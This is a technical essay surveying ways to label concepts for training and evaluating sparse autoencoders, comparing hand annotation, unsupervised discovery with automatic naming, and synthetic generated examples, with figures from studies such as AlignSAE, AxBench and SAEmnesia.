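| SkinCon | 48 | 3,886 images | One dermatologist |

The number of concepts in a dataset overstates its coverage, because many of them have few examples. Broden accepts concepts with as few as 10 examples, and *Extracting Interpretable Concept-Based Decision Trees from CNNs* (2019) found only about 200 with at least 1,000. In SkinCon's main set of 3,230 images, 22 of the 48 concepts have at least 50 images. ADE20K's benchmark for outlining individual objects uses only the 100 most frequent categories, because most of the others have too few examples.

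### Time and money

CUAD is the most expensive of these sets. The law students who labelled it trained for 70 to 100 hours each and followed more than 100 pages of rules, and three other people checked every annotation. Hendrycks and colleagues valued the work at over $2 million, or more than $150 per labelled clause. They based this on 9,283 pages, at least four reviews of each page, 5 to 10 minutes per review and $500 an hour. The project probably paid much less, because $500 an hour is what a large American law firm charges for a lawyer's time.

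Crowd workers cost far less. Rahman, Murthy and colleagues (2021), in *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection*, spent about $5,000 on labels for 9,667 tweets. Three workers judged each tweet, so each judgement cost about 17 cents.

Lin and colleagues report that workers spent about 20,000 hours identifying which categories appear in each COCO photograph. Eight workers checked each photograph, which works out to about 27 seconds per worker. Marking every object took another 10,000 hours, and tracing the outlines took at least 22 hours per thousand objects, or about 55,000 hours for all 2.5 million. Someone who only needs to know whether a concept is present could skip the marking and tracing.

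### Finding examples of a rare concept

Suppose a concept occurs in one passage in 100,000 and an SAE needs 200 positive examples of it. A person would have to read about 20 million random passages to find them. At ten seconds each, that would take nearly 56,000 hours, or 28 years of full-time work.

A filter, such as a keyword search, makes this manageable. If one in ten of its hits contains the concept, the person reads 2,000 passages in less than six hours. But the labels then include only the forms of the concept that the filter can find, and it is hard to discover what it misses. If the filter catches half of all occurrences, a checker would have to read about 200,000 rejected passages, on average, to find one that it missed.

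Hate speech is a milder case of the same problem. Rahman and colleagues cite an estimate that less than 3% of tweets are hateful. Many earlier datasets therefore include only tweets that contain words from a list, which misses hostility expressed in ordinary words. In another earlier dataset, 31% of the tweets were hateful, but one user had written 96% of the racist ones.

Rahman and colleagues used classifiers instead of word lists to select tweets for labelling. They trained five kinds of classifier on each of five existing datasets, kept every tweet that any of the models scored above a threshold, and sampled from those at random. Taking only the highest-scoring tweets had produced less variety. Of the tweets they labelled, 14.1% were hateful. By their measure, the new dataset covered more of the hate speech on Twitter than the best earlier one (14.6% against 10.4%). Existing detectors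 did much worse on it, which suggests that the older data was too narrow.

This approach depends on earlier datasets, and most rare concepts have none. Active learning needs only a few starting examples. A classifier trained on them picks the next items for people to label, learns from their labels, and repeats. In a test on the finished dataset, it found about 80% of the hateful tweets at half the cost. *Similarity Search for Efficient Active Learning and Search of Rare Concepts* (2020) makes the method practical for billions of items by considering only the nearest neighbours of those already labelled. The method could presumably still miss forms of the concept that look nothing like the starting examples.

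### Every concept in every passage

Ideally, an SAE with thousands of supervised latents would have a yes or no for every concept in every passage. Monson and colleagues used language models to build a library of 33,732 concepts from 44 million passages. For people to fill in that grid, they would have to make

$$33{,}732 \times 44{,}000{,}000 \approx 1.5 \times 10^{12}$$

judgements. At one second each, the work would take about 206,000 years of full-time labour. At one cent each, it would cost nearly $15 billion.

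Dataset builders avoid labelling every example for every concept, even when the full grid would be a tiny fraction of this size. Lin and colleagues considered 91 questions per photograph too expensive, so they first asked about 11 broad groups, such as animals, and moved to the specific categories in a group only after a yes. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) describes a similar hierarchy of questions, whose cost can grow with the logarithm of the number of object categories when few of them appear in an image.

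Cimpoi and colleagues calculated that labelling every texture image for every attribute, with five answers to each question, would take 1.2 million answers and cost about $12,000 at one cent each. Instead, they labelled a few images of each texture for every attribute, worked out which attributes tend to occur together, and then asked about only the 10 or so most likely attributes for each remaining image. In theory this cut the cost to $546, but they spent about $2,500, partly because they paid more than a cent per answer. The labels were complete for at least 75% of the images. For another 20%, about one attribute in four was missing.

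Gupta and colleagues also objected that the grid forces a yes or no in ambiguous cases. In LVIS, each category has one set of images in which workers looked for every instance and another in which they confirmed there was none. For all other images, the category's status is unknown.

SAE researchers could do the same and apply each concept's label term only to passages that people had judged for that concept. If each concept needs 200 positive passages, and one in ten of the passages its filter selects is positive, the 33,732 concepts would need about 67 million judgements, far fewer than the trillion in the full grid. At 17 cents each, they would cost roughly $12 million with one person judging each passage. But this cheaper plan needs a working filter for every concept, and it leaves nearly all of the grid unlabelled.

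### Problems that a larger budget does not solve

**Expert knowledge.** One dermatologist with six years' experience labelled SkinCon, and two others independently relabelled 956 images. Daneshjou and colleagues report 94% agreement, which is less impressive if that figure counts all 48 answers for each image. In a sample of 323 images, the labels marked an average of 3.4 concepts as present, so someone who ticked nothing would have agreed with them about 93% of the time.

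Experts can also miss the same things. *When Annotation Patterns Are Learned* (Li, Bigliardi-Qi and colleagues, 2026) compared SkinCon's labels for light and dark skin within the same disease. The odds of a label for erythema (reddening) were about one-sixth as high on dark skin, where redness is harder to see in a photograph. The researchers then trained a model with a layer of named concepts, a close relative of a supervised SAE. The model reproduced most of the gap on new images. Captions that other dermatologists had checked using the same photographs did not settle whether the missing labels were mistakes, and more opinions based on those photographs would not help.

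The toxicity labels behind G-SAE, for example, leave out how much people would disagree about a text. *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020), the source of the data, scored its texts with Perspective API because there were too many for people to annotate. According to *aiXamine* (2025), a score of 0.7 means that seven in ten human moderators would call the text toxic. Härle and colleagues turned these scores into binary labels with a threshold of 0.5, so a text that 51% of people would call toxic gets the same label as one that everybody would, and the opposite label from a text at 49%. They could have kept this information by training on the scores themselves, which also work with their cross-entropy loss.

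The toxicity cut-off is a choice. *The Structure of Toxic Conversations on Twitter* (2021) chose 0.531 after comparing scores with human labels, while *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021) used 0.75. The human annotators in the Twitter study agreed only modestly, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.32 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). *ToxiREX* (2026) sorts such disagreements by cause: errors, which careful checking can fix; cases where both answers are right; disagreements that follow from an earlier one; and those that fit none of these descriptions.

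Hand labeling requires deciding how specific each concept should be. Lin and colleagues chose "dog" over both "mammal" and "German shepherd" because it is the word people normally use. In a larger vocabulary, labels can overlap. Gupta and colleagues give the example of a toy deer, where a detector's correct output of "deer" looks wrong if the annotator wrote only "toy". Cimpoi and colleagues merged "coiled", "spiraled" and "corkscrewed" into one attribute. When *Describing Textures using Natural Language* (2020) let people describe the same images freely, 655 phrases came up often enough to be included, compared with the original 47 fixed attributes.

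A model's own categories may differ from the ones people label. Dalvi and colleagues found that BERT separated decimal numbers in percentages from those in sums of money, while a standard grammatical tag covers both. They compared all 1,000 clusters with ten existing sets of linguistic categories. Parts of speech matched 30% of the clusters, upper and lower case matched 23%, and no other set matched more than 10%.

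These choices affect tests of SAEs as well as training. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) matched latents to COCO's labels and to 312 hand-labelled bird attributes. They acknowledge that the annotations' quality and level of detail limit what such a test can measure.

Goyal, Daumé and colleagues argue in *Causal Differentiating Concepts* that supervision favours simple concepts that people know how to annotate, such as verb tense or the language of a text. The way people build datasets supports this. Lin and colleagues got some of their candidate categories by asking children aged four to eight to name objects, and they dropped categories for which they would have struggled to find 5,000 instances. Cimpoi and colleagues kept "zigzagged" but left out "messy" because it was too subjective. Many of the concepts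 that matter in an audit, such as toxicity, are subjective in a similar way.

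## The case for training without labels and naming features afterwards

Hand labels cover only concepts that somebody thought of, so they don't help reveal unanticipated problems. The alternative is to train the SAE without labels, look at what its latents respond to, and then name them.

### Concepts that nobody thought to look for

Peng and colleagues defend this approach by separating tasks that start with a known concept, such as detecting toxic text or making a model less sycophantic, from tasks that look for an unknown one, such as finding out why readers click on some headlines and not others. The unknown concept may be a familiar one, such as surprise. It is "unknown" only because the researcher could not have picked it out in advance.

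Peng and colleagues argue that the discouraging results for SAEs come from tasks where the concept is already known. In one such study, Kantamneni and colleagues tested classifiers on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player. Classifiers trained on SAE latents did no better than classifiers trained on the raw activations of Gemma 2 9B, even with few labels, noisy labels or very uneven classes. Simpler methods also outperformed SAEs on AxBench, a benchmark for detecting and steering concepts. Peng and colleagues accept these results. If labels exist for a concept, a probe may well be enough, but researchers can't use a probe to find out which concepts to look for.

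Movva and colleagues studied headlines by training an SAE on numerical representations of the texts, selecting the latents that best predicted engagement, and having a language model name them. Each name became a hypothesis, such as "headlines about protest get more clicks". This produced more statistically significant hypotheses than asking a language model directly or using older methods such as topic modelling, and human raters found them more helpful. The same approach, applied to human ratings used to train chatbots, showed that raters often preferred toxic answers and tended to reject answers that emphasized environmental sustainability.

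Lindsey and colleagues used a close relative of SAEs to study how a language model writes. Given a first line ending in "grab it", the model completed the couplet with a line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and for words that rhyme with "it" were active at the end of the first line, before the model began the second. The researchers then intervened on the model and confirmed that it had planned the rhyme. Someone labelling concepts beforehand would probably not have thought to label examples of "about to write 'rabbit'".

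Unreliable latents are also less of a problem for discovery than for detection. Once a latent has led a researcher to the hypothesis that surprise predicts clicks, the researcher can annotate headlines for surprise and test the hypothesis without the SAE. The test can succeed even if the latent missed half the surprising headlines. It should use new headlines, though, because about 50 out of 1,000 irrelevant latents would appear to predict clicks at the usual 5% significance level.

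### How a language model names a latent

An SAE may have tens of thousands of latents, too many for people to name by hand. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used a typical automatic procedure:

1. Collect up to 15 passages on which the latent fires most strongly.
2. Ask a language model for a short description of what they share, such as "math expressions".
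3. Assemble 100 new test passages, 50 that activate the latent at various strengths and 50 random ones that do not.
4. Give a second language model the description alone and have it predict which of the 100 passages activate the latent.

The score is the share of correct predictions, so guessing would give 0.5. The first language model sees only the strongest examples, but the test includes weaker ones, so a description that fits only the strongest scores lower.

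The score is much worse at detecting a description that is too broad. Suppose a latent fires only on the Golden Gate Bridge and the description is "famous landmarks". The second model will correctly accept the 50 activating passages and reject nearly all of the others, because few random passages mention a landmark. The score also reveals little about what the latent misses. If a concept occurs in one passage in 1,000 and the latent misses half of those, there is only about a 2.5% chance that the 50 random passages include a missed case.

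Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, survey other ways to score a description. In an early, stricter method from OpenAI, a language model used the description to predict how strongly a neuron would fire on every token. Only about 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL had descriptions that scored 0.8 or higher. Neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so SAE latents should be easier to describe. Feldhus and Kopf also warn that descriptions tend to be too generic and change with the wording of the prompt. They consider interventions the most rigorous test, in which a researcher artificially activates the latent and checks whether the model's output changes as the description predicts.

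Naming features after training still requires labels, because each yes or no from the second model is a machine annotation. Scoring all 73,728 latents in one of Korznikov and colleagues' SAEs would take more than 7 million of these annotations. Since they are made after training, a wrong one can spoil a latent's name, but they can neither damage nor improve the latent itself.

### Scores that random features can match

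Latents can get high naming scores even when there is little to discover. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, trained SAEs on untrained language models with random weights and found the latents about as interpretable as those from trained models. In a forum thread, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, one commenter summarized replies from several interpretability researchers, who accepted the result but attributed part of it to the naming procedure. The commenter added that the sample latents from the random models all responded to single tokens. This is a weak kind of interpretability, because even an untrained model's activations carry information about the current token.

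Korznikov and colleagues randomized parts of the SAE instead of the model. They compared SAEs trained normally on Gemma-2-2B with three restricted versions. The first froze the decoder directions at random values, and the second froze the encoder directions at random values. The third let each decoder direction change but kept its cosine similarity to its random starting point at 0.8 or above. The table gives results for one type of top-k SAE. Detection is the accuracy of a classifier that uses a single latent. The editing score measures whether changing latents can alter one fact, such as the country Paris is in, while leaving others alone.

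| Version | Variance explained | Detection | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Decoder near random start | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Decoder fixed | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Encoder fixed | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

The average naming score was 0.90 for the fully trained SAE and 0.88 for the one whose decoder stayed near its random initial values. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that these measures cannot show that an SAE has learned meaningful features. They present this as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not as a rejection of SAEs.

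The criticism is sound, but the best baseline was less random than the word "random" suggests. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 to almost any other direction, because nearly all directions in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional activations are close to perpendicular. The encoder, which determines when a latent fires, was also trained, and the naming score depends only on when a latent fires. With the encoder fixed, only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7. Full training also did significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on detection and 20 of 30 on editing.

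The tests themselves are noisy. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin audited SAEBench, the standard suite of SAE tests, and concluded that researchers should stop using two of its metrics. The other metrics varied more between repeated runs than people had assumed.

### Better training instead of better labels

Korznikov and colleagues also tried to recover features they had planted. They built artificial activations from 3,200 features, about 20 of them active at a time. The most common feature appeared in roughly one example in 16 and the rarest in one in 300,000. Four types of SAE each explained 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, and a standard top-k SAE recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common.

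Some of this may be fixable without labels. Choi and colleagues replace the encoder with a separate optimization for each activation. Their method alternates between two steps. The first finds a small set of latents that reconstructs the activation well, then re-estimates their strengths without the sparsity penalty, which would otherwise make them too small. The second holds the strengths fixed and updates the decoder directions. An extra penalty discourages latents that fire together from pointing in nearly the same direction.

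Choi and colleagues tested how much of the problem lay in the encoder by taking ordinary SAEs trained on artificial data, keeping their directions, and recalculating only the strengths. In a standard SAE trained on data with 3,072 true features, this raised the correlation between estimated and true strengths from 0.83 to 0.98. But a top-k SAE trained on data with 12,288 true features had learned the wrong directions, and recalculating left the correlation at 0.02. The better estimates are therefore needed during training.

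On real models, the strengths agreed 35.9% more between training runs than the average for six kinds of SAE. In the artificial tests, methods whose results agreed more between runs also tended to recover more of the ground truth, with a correlation of 0.90 for directions. Checking agreement also guards against stopping training too early. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* reports that, with limited computing power, reconstruction can seem to have converged while directions from different runs are hardly more alike than random ones.

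The artificial features in both studies occurred independently, so the results don't show that better optimization would separate concepts that usually occur together, such as legal language and formal tone.

### Checking latents against human annotations

Klotz and colleagues compared unsupervised latents with the hand-labelled bird attributes and with the 80 kinds of object in COCO. They trained four types of SAE, with 128 to 4,096 latents, on image representations from CLIP, which learns from images and their captions, and DINOv2, which learns from images alone.

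For each concept, they looked for the latent whose firing matched the labels with the highest F1. Because an SAE may split a concept across several latents, they also tried small groups. They chose the best latent, set aside the positive examples it had found, looked for another latent to cover the rest, and stopped when the group no longer improved. A larger SAE is more likely to match a concept by chance, so they subtracted the score of an untrained SAE of the same size.

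A latent can match a label for the wrong reason. One that matched "sports ball" responded to tennis scenes in general, including a scene with no visible ball. Klotz and colleagues therefore used an image-editing model to make pairs of pictures that differed in one respect. In 2,933 pairs the edit changed a bird's attribute, such as a plain breast to a spotted one, and in 2,534 pairs it removed an object from a photograph. If a latent tracks the labelled concept, it should switch on or off when the edit adds or removes that concept.

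Trained SAEs clearly beat untrained ones on both tests, and the untrained ones scored close to zero on the edited pairs. This is encouraging, though a completely untrained SAE is easier to beat than Korznikov and colleagues' partly trained versions. Härle and colleagues' Feature Monosemanticity Score distinguished trained from untrained SAEs on COCO, but barely did so on the bird data.

All the SAEs matched the bird attributes much less closely than supervised probes trained on the same representations. The representations contained the information, but no small group of latents isolated it. For "orange upperparts", the best group responded to orange birds wherever the colour was. For "purple underparts", which is rare, none of the four images that most activated the matched latents showed the attribute. Adding latents did not reliably help. In top-k SAEs trained on CLIP's bird representations,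 matches with the labels improved up to 2,048 latents, but responses to the edited pairs peaked early and then got much worse.

A latent that matches none of the labels could be noise, or it could represent a concept that nobody anticipated. Finding such concepts is one attraction of unsupervised training.

### Hierarchies among the features

Thousands of named latents are easier to search if specific ones are grouped under general ones. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) tested six types of SAE on image representations from CLIP, DINOv2 and Gemma 4 E2B. For most SAE types, they used 500,000 images to find pairs in which one latent nearly always fired when another did, and treated the first as the parent. They then used another 500,000 images to check, among other things, whether parents were more general than their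 children and whether parent and child activations rose and fell together.

On CLIP, a standard top-k SAE yielded a hierarchy of 2,120 latents, about a third of the total, but only 80 of them were at the third level or deeper. An SAE trained at several levels of sparsity at once yielded a hierarchy of 3,341 latents, with 1,147 at those deeper levels. H-SAE arranges all its features in two levels by design, but its child features were almost never more specific than their parents.

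Some of the groupings show why people might prefer discovering features to starting with a list of labels. One SAE put swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiard tables under a single parent, apparently because CLIP had learned from captions that use the word "pool" for more than one of them. An annotator working from a list of objects probably wouldn't have thought to test for that grouping.

Absorption remained a problem. Grandien and colleagues found both the familiar kind, in which a general latent switches off when a more specific one fires, and a "soft" kind, in which both fire but the general one weakens as the specific one strengthens. A latent correctly named "tennis" might therefore fire only weakly on an obvious picture of a tennis racket, which would mislead a user who reads its strength as a measure of how much tennis is present. Grandien and colleagues suggest that a less sparse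 SAE with more consistent activations could be more useful.

### Discovering image features, then naming them

Gong, Zhang and Dou (2026), in *Concepts from Representations*, built an image classifier from discovered features. They trained an SAE on CLIP's image representations and collected the images that most activated each latent. One model described those images, and another condensed the descriptions into candidate concepts and scored them. It gave high scores only to concepts that are visible, help distinguish the categories, and do not describe irrelevant background. Gong and colleagues discarded the rest, then picked a varied subset that together could reconstruct CLIP's representations.

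The final classifier is a concept bottleneck model, which makes its predictions from named concepts and is closely related to a supervised SAE. It expresses each image as a weighted sum of a few concepts, using CLIP's representation of each concept's *name* as the direction. The classifier does not use the original latents, so a poor name for a latent becomes a separate concept with its own direction.

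Across 11 datasets, the classifier's accuracy was 86.97%, compared with 87.38% for a linear probe on CLIP's representations and 85.72% for LaBo, an earlier method in which a language model proposes concepts without seeing the images. In a study, 39 volunteers also rated its explanations above those based on concepts proposed without images. Some explanations were unconvincing, though. One correct identification of a Tibetan terrier was based partly on the concept "an animal with a black-tipped tail", which also helped to identify a rooster. The classifier trailed the probe by nearly two percentage points on skin tumours, which general-purpose models may struggle to describe in the right terms.

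The filter suits people who want a sensible classifier, but an auditor would probably want to keep what it removes. A model's reliance on irrelevant background is the kind of unexpected flaw that discovery is supposed to reveal.

### When one particular concept has to be there

None of these methods lets a user ask for a particular concept. The purple birds and the planted features both suggest that the methods are most likely to miss a concept when it is rare.

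Researchers who have the labelled examples needed to search for a concept's latent could instead use them to train a probe, or to supervise a latent from the start. Peng and colleagues largely concede this point, but they cite newer work in which SAEs do better on known concepts, and they expect further improvement.

An auditor who finds no latent for deception also cannot conclude that the model doesn't represent it. In Klotz and colleagues' study, probes detected bird attributes that the SAEs had not isolated.

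## The case for generating examples whose labels are known

Suppose an auditor wants a latent for deception and cannot find one in an unsupervised SAE. Training such a latent takes labelled examples of deception, and natural text may contain very few. A language model can write them instead. The auditor can then label each example from its prompt, marking deception as present if the prompt asked for a deceptive reply, without reading the reply itself.

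Generating examples with known labels removes the search for rare ones, because a language model can write as many as the auditor asks for. Each example generated for the benchmark *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) cost less than $0.00006. At that price, about 2,800 examples cost as much as one crowd worker's 17-cent judgement of a tweet.

Researchers can also ask a language model for examples that separate a concept from features that usually occur with it. For a latent that represents formal tone, the model can write many texts that are formal but not legal. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) describes training data for sycophancy built on this principle. In each example, a professor states a belief and asks what the assistant believes. The reply counts as sycophantic only if it agrees with a false belief. In 29% of the non-sycophantic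 examples, the assistant agrees with a true belief, so a detector that only recognizes agreement gets those wrong.

The labels can still be wrong, because they record what the researcher asked for and the generator may have produced something else. Generated examples may also differ from natural ones in ways that a latent could learn instead of the concept.

### AlignSAE and the invented biographies

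One way to be sure of the labels is to generate the examples from templates. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *AlignSAE*, invented 1,000 people and gave each a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and work city. They fine-tuned the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 to memorize the biographies and answer questions about them. They then froze the model and trained an SAE on its activations at the last token of each question, just before the answer. Each question's concept label is the relation it is about, so "When was Jesse Tate born?" is labeled "birth date".

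The SAE has six reserved latents, one for each relation, and 10,000 free ones. For the first 100 passes through the data, it trains without labels. For the next 500, it trains on the full loss:

$$L = L_{rec} + 0.001\,L_{sparse} + L_{align} + 0.01\,L_{decor} + 0.5\,L_{answer}.$$

The first two terms are the usual reconstruction error and an L1 penalty on the free latents. If the question asks about relation $r$, the alignment loss is

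$$L_{align} = -\log\frac{e^{z_r}}{\sum_{s=1}^{6} e^{z_s}}.$$

When all six reserved latents fire equally, this loss is $\log 6 \approx 1.79$. If the right one fires at 3 and the others stay at 0, it drops to 0.22. The loss treats the six latents as mutually exclusive options, whereas G-SAE makes a separate yes-or-no prediction for each concept. This suits questions that ask about exactly one relation, but it would not suit a passage that contains two of the concepts, or none.

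The decorrelation loss adds up the squared covariances between each reserved latent and each free one. Without it, a free latent could carry a second copy of "birth city", and changing the reserved latent would leave that copy in place.

The answer loss measures how well a small extra network predicts the first token of the answer from the strength of the reserved latent alone. Yang and colleagues say this guarantees that the latent is sufficient to predict the answer, which seems too strong. A single number can't easily encode which of 341 universities someone attended, and in one of their tests the answer loss was still about 3.4 after training, which means the network typically gave the right token a probability of about 3%.

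Yang and colleagues tested the latents on reworded questions, such as "What is X's birth date?" where the SAE had trained on "When was X born?" They also ran swaps, in which they added the decoder column of a different reserved latent to the activation. A swap succeeded only if the model then gave the correct value of the other attribute for the same person. After one successful swap, the model was asked when Megan Valencia was born and named the city where she works. The table shows the results at layer 6, the best of GPT-2's 12 layers, with different parts of the loss removed. A random guess would pick the right latent 16.7% of the time.

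| Training | Right latent fires most, new wording | Successful swaps |
|---|---|---|
| Full loss | 91.2% | 84.7% |
| No alignment loss | 16.7% | 5.3% |
| No decorrelation loss | 68.9% | 4.6% |
| No answer loss | 17.2% | 72.0% |

The abstract of *AlignSAE* reports that 94.8% of swaps succeeded, but the results tables give 84.7%. Both figures are high, and three-quarters of the failed swaps still produced the right kind of answer, such as the wrong university. But the success rate depended on the strength of the intervention and was 54% at strength 1, 85% at strength 2 and 23% at strength 10.

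The alignment loss failed almost completely without the answer loss, which is odd because it still rewards the right latent directly. Skipping the unsupervised phase had a milder effect. The right latents still fired, but reconstruction error was 61% higher.

The test questions were worded much like the training questions. "What is X's field of study?" was a training question and "What field did X study in?" a test question, so a latent that responded to the words "field" and "study" would have passed. Yang and colleagues also had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write more freely worded questions, one of which asked for the calendar date of a person's "arrival". They left these questions out of the main tests because GPT-2 often could not answer them.

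A harder task chained two relations from a set of 20, as in "Who is the friend of the report of Avery?" The model had to name the intermediate person and then the final one. The right latent fired most strongly at both steps every time, but only 7.86% of swaps succeeded. The rate was between 1.5% and 2.7% with an ordinary SAE, and would be about 1.7% if one of the 60 people were picked at random. AlignSAE also did better than directions from a plain probe, even though the probe identified the relation almost perfectly. Yang and colleagues suggest that changing one position in one layer cannot redirect a computation that draws on every earlier token.

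They then tried 91 relations from FB15K, a collection of facts about subjects such as films, places and sports teams. The right latent fired most strongly on 98.7% of the training questions and 75.7% of questions with unseen wording or people, where chance is 1.1%. This trial measured only whether the right latent fired. All the experiments used GPT-2 fine-tuned on the relevant data, so the results show that reserved latents can work in a model that has learned a tidy set of facts, but are much weaker evidence about a large model trained on ordinary text.

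### AxBench: a language model writes the examples

Templates work for birth dates but not for most of what an auditor cares about. For AxBench, Wu and colleagues had GPT-4o mini write examples for 500 concepts from a short description of each. They used the examples to test methods on Gemma 2 2B and 9B. For each concept:

1. GPT-4o mini decides whether the concept belongs to ordinary text, code or mathematics, and the researchers draw random instructions of that type.
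2. GPT-4o mini answers 72 of these instructions while working the concept into each response. These are the positive training examples.
3. The Gemma model under test answers another 72 instructions in its usual way. These are the negatives, and all the concepts share them to save money.
4. For the test set only, GPT-4o mini also writes hard negatives, which use a related word in a different sense. If the concept were river banks, a hard negative might mention a savings bank.

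The table gives averages over two layers in each model. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5. For steering, a language model judge gave each response three ratings from 0 to 2, for containing the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The steering score is their harmonic mean.

| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between average activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
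| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| SAE latent chosen with the labels | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not applicable |
| SAE latent chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |

ReFT-r1, Wu and colleagues' own method, learns one direction that both detects the concept and, when added to the activations, makes the positive examples more likely. It came closest to prompting among the methods that steer through activations, though the best fine-tuning method scored higher, at 0.741. Good detection did not guarantee good steering, since the linear probe ranked near the top at detection but below the ordinary SAE at steering.

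The concept descriptions came from Neuronpedia, a website that publishes automatic descriptions of SAE latents, and they described latents in the SAEs being tested. This could bias the comparison in either direction. It helps the SAE because every concept is supposed to have a latent, whereas an auditor who chooses a concept independently may find no latent for it. It hurts the SAE when the description is wrong. For example, if a Golden Gate Bridge latent is described as "famous landmarks", GPT-4o mini will also write about the Eiffel Tower, and the latent will miss those examples. The supervised methods avoid this problem because they train on the Eiffel Tower examples too.

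For detection, the second bias was probably large. When Wu and colleagues chose a latent using the training labels instead of the description, the SAE's score rose from 0.695 to 0.917. They accept that the SAE performed poorly partly because the descriptions tend to be about individual tokens and miss more abstract concepts. Choosing by label did not improve steering, although this method selects latents for how well they detect the concept, not for their effect on the output.

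The supervised methods in AxBench each learn a separate direction for one concept, and none of them is an SAE. The benchmark shows that about a hundred generated examples can produce a better detector than an ordinary SAE, but it does not test whether they would also produce a good reserved latent.

### Prompts as labels for image generators

With image generators, the label can come from the prompt. The prompt "a bear in Cubist style" names both the object and the style. *SAEmnesia* (Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues, 2025) used such labels to make Stable Diffusion 1.5 stop drawing chosen objects. Stable Diffusion starts from noise and removes it in steps, guided by the prompt. Cassano and colleagues wrote 80 prompts for each of 20 objects, added 50 styles, and recorded the activations for every patch of the image at all 50 steps.

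They start with an SAE trained without labels and find, for each concept, the latent that already responds to it most distinctively. They then train that latent further to fire strongly whenever the prompt names the concept. The label term is the half of SCAR's cross-entropy that applies when a concept is present. It omits the half for absent concepts, so an L1 penalty has to keep the latent inactive elsewhere. Another term discourages object latents from firing at the same time as style latents. The labels are rough, since if the prompt names a bear, a patch of sky behind it also counts as "bear".

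To erase an object, Cassano and colleagues multiply its latent by a negative number while the model generates an image. They compared SAEmnesia with SAeUron, which does the same with an unsupervised SAE and may need several latents for one object. The score averages how often the object disappears, how often other objects remain recognizable, and how often the style remains recognizable. SAEmnesia scored 91.5% and SAeUron 82.3%. SAEmnesia was also much quicker to tune, with 7 settings to try for each concept instead of SAeUron's 210. SalUn, which adjusts some of the generator's own weights, scored higher than both on objects, at 94.3%.

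Erasing many objects at once did more damage. When nine were erased, SAEmnesia removed them successfully 92.4% of the time, compared with 64% for SAeUron. The content that was supposed to be kept was recognizable only 60.9% of the time with SAEmnesia and 48.4% with SAeUron. Similar objects still interfere with one another. Cassano and colleagues worked with 70 concepts and expect that keeping latents separate could become difficult with 20,000 or more.

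El Harzli, Wallner and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised sparse auto-encoders for interpretable and compositional representations*, go further and drop the encoder. They wrote about 1,500 prompts from a list of attributes, such as hair colour, pose and objects in the hand, and took the numerical representation that Stable Diffusion 3.5 computes for each prompt. Each attribute has a block of ten numbers in the sparse code. The block is zero if the prompt lacks the attribute. If the prompt has it, the block holds ten learned numbers, the same ten for every such prompt. With the prompt representations in the columns of $X$ and the codes in the columns of $Y$, training minimizes

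$$\|X - W\,\sigma(Y)\|$$

over the decoder $W$ and the learned numbers. The labels fix which entries of $Y$ are zero, so the loss needs no sparsity penalty.

To edit an image, El Harzli and colleagues replace one block with another and pass the decoded result to the image generator. They tested this on combinations missing from the training prompts, such as a blond, blue-eyed character in a setting where every blue-eyed character had brown hair. The hair changed colour in all of the more than 50 images they looked at, although other details sometimes changed too. They note that hair colour may be an easy case.

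In this design, the code contains only the listed attributes, so two prompts with the same attributes get the same reconstruction, however else they differ. The method also has no encoder, so it cannot detect an attribute in a new prompt. It is useful for editing, but it would not help an auditor who wants to know which concepts are active. El Harzli and colleagues describe a version with an encoder but did not train it.

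### Tell-tale wording

In AxBench, a classifier that only counts words, without using the model's activations, scored 0.914 on detection, close to the best methods. Some of the concepts may be about particular words, but Wu and colleagues attribute the result to statistical biases in generated text.

A detector could also do well by learning to tell which model wrote the text, because GPT-4o mini wrote the positive training examples and Gemma wrote the negatives. Such a detector would misclassify the hard negatives, which GPT-4o mini also wrote, but they are only part of the test. Testing detectors trained on generated text on text from other sources gives better evidence. The most direct experiments use probes, which reserved latents closely resemble.

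In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) wanted to flag conversations in which a model's answer could have serious consequences. The first examples GPT-4o wrote relied too heavily on particular words, so the researchers had it invent situations first and then write several requests for each, in different tones, lengths and languages. They also used a word-counting classifier to find and discard examples whose labels could be predicted from words such as "minor" or "trivial".

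The researchers tested their probes, which were trained on activations from Llama 3.3 70B, on six other datasets, five of them natural. The probes transferred well, with the best type averaging an AUC above 0.95 on the four datasets that had a development split. They did less well when the threshold was set to allow only 1% false alarms. The best probe then caught 43% of the high-stakes cases, compared with 55% for the best language model monitor. GPT-4o labelled the test data as well, so any misconception it has about high stakes would appear in both the training and test labels, though the researchers checked some of the labels by hand and found them consistent with their own.

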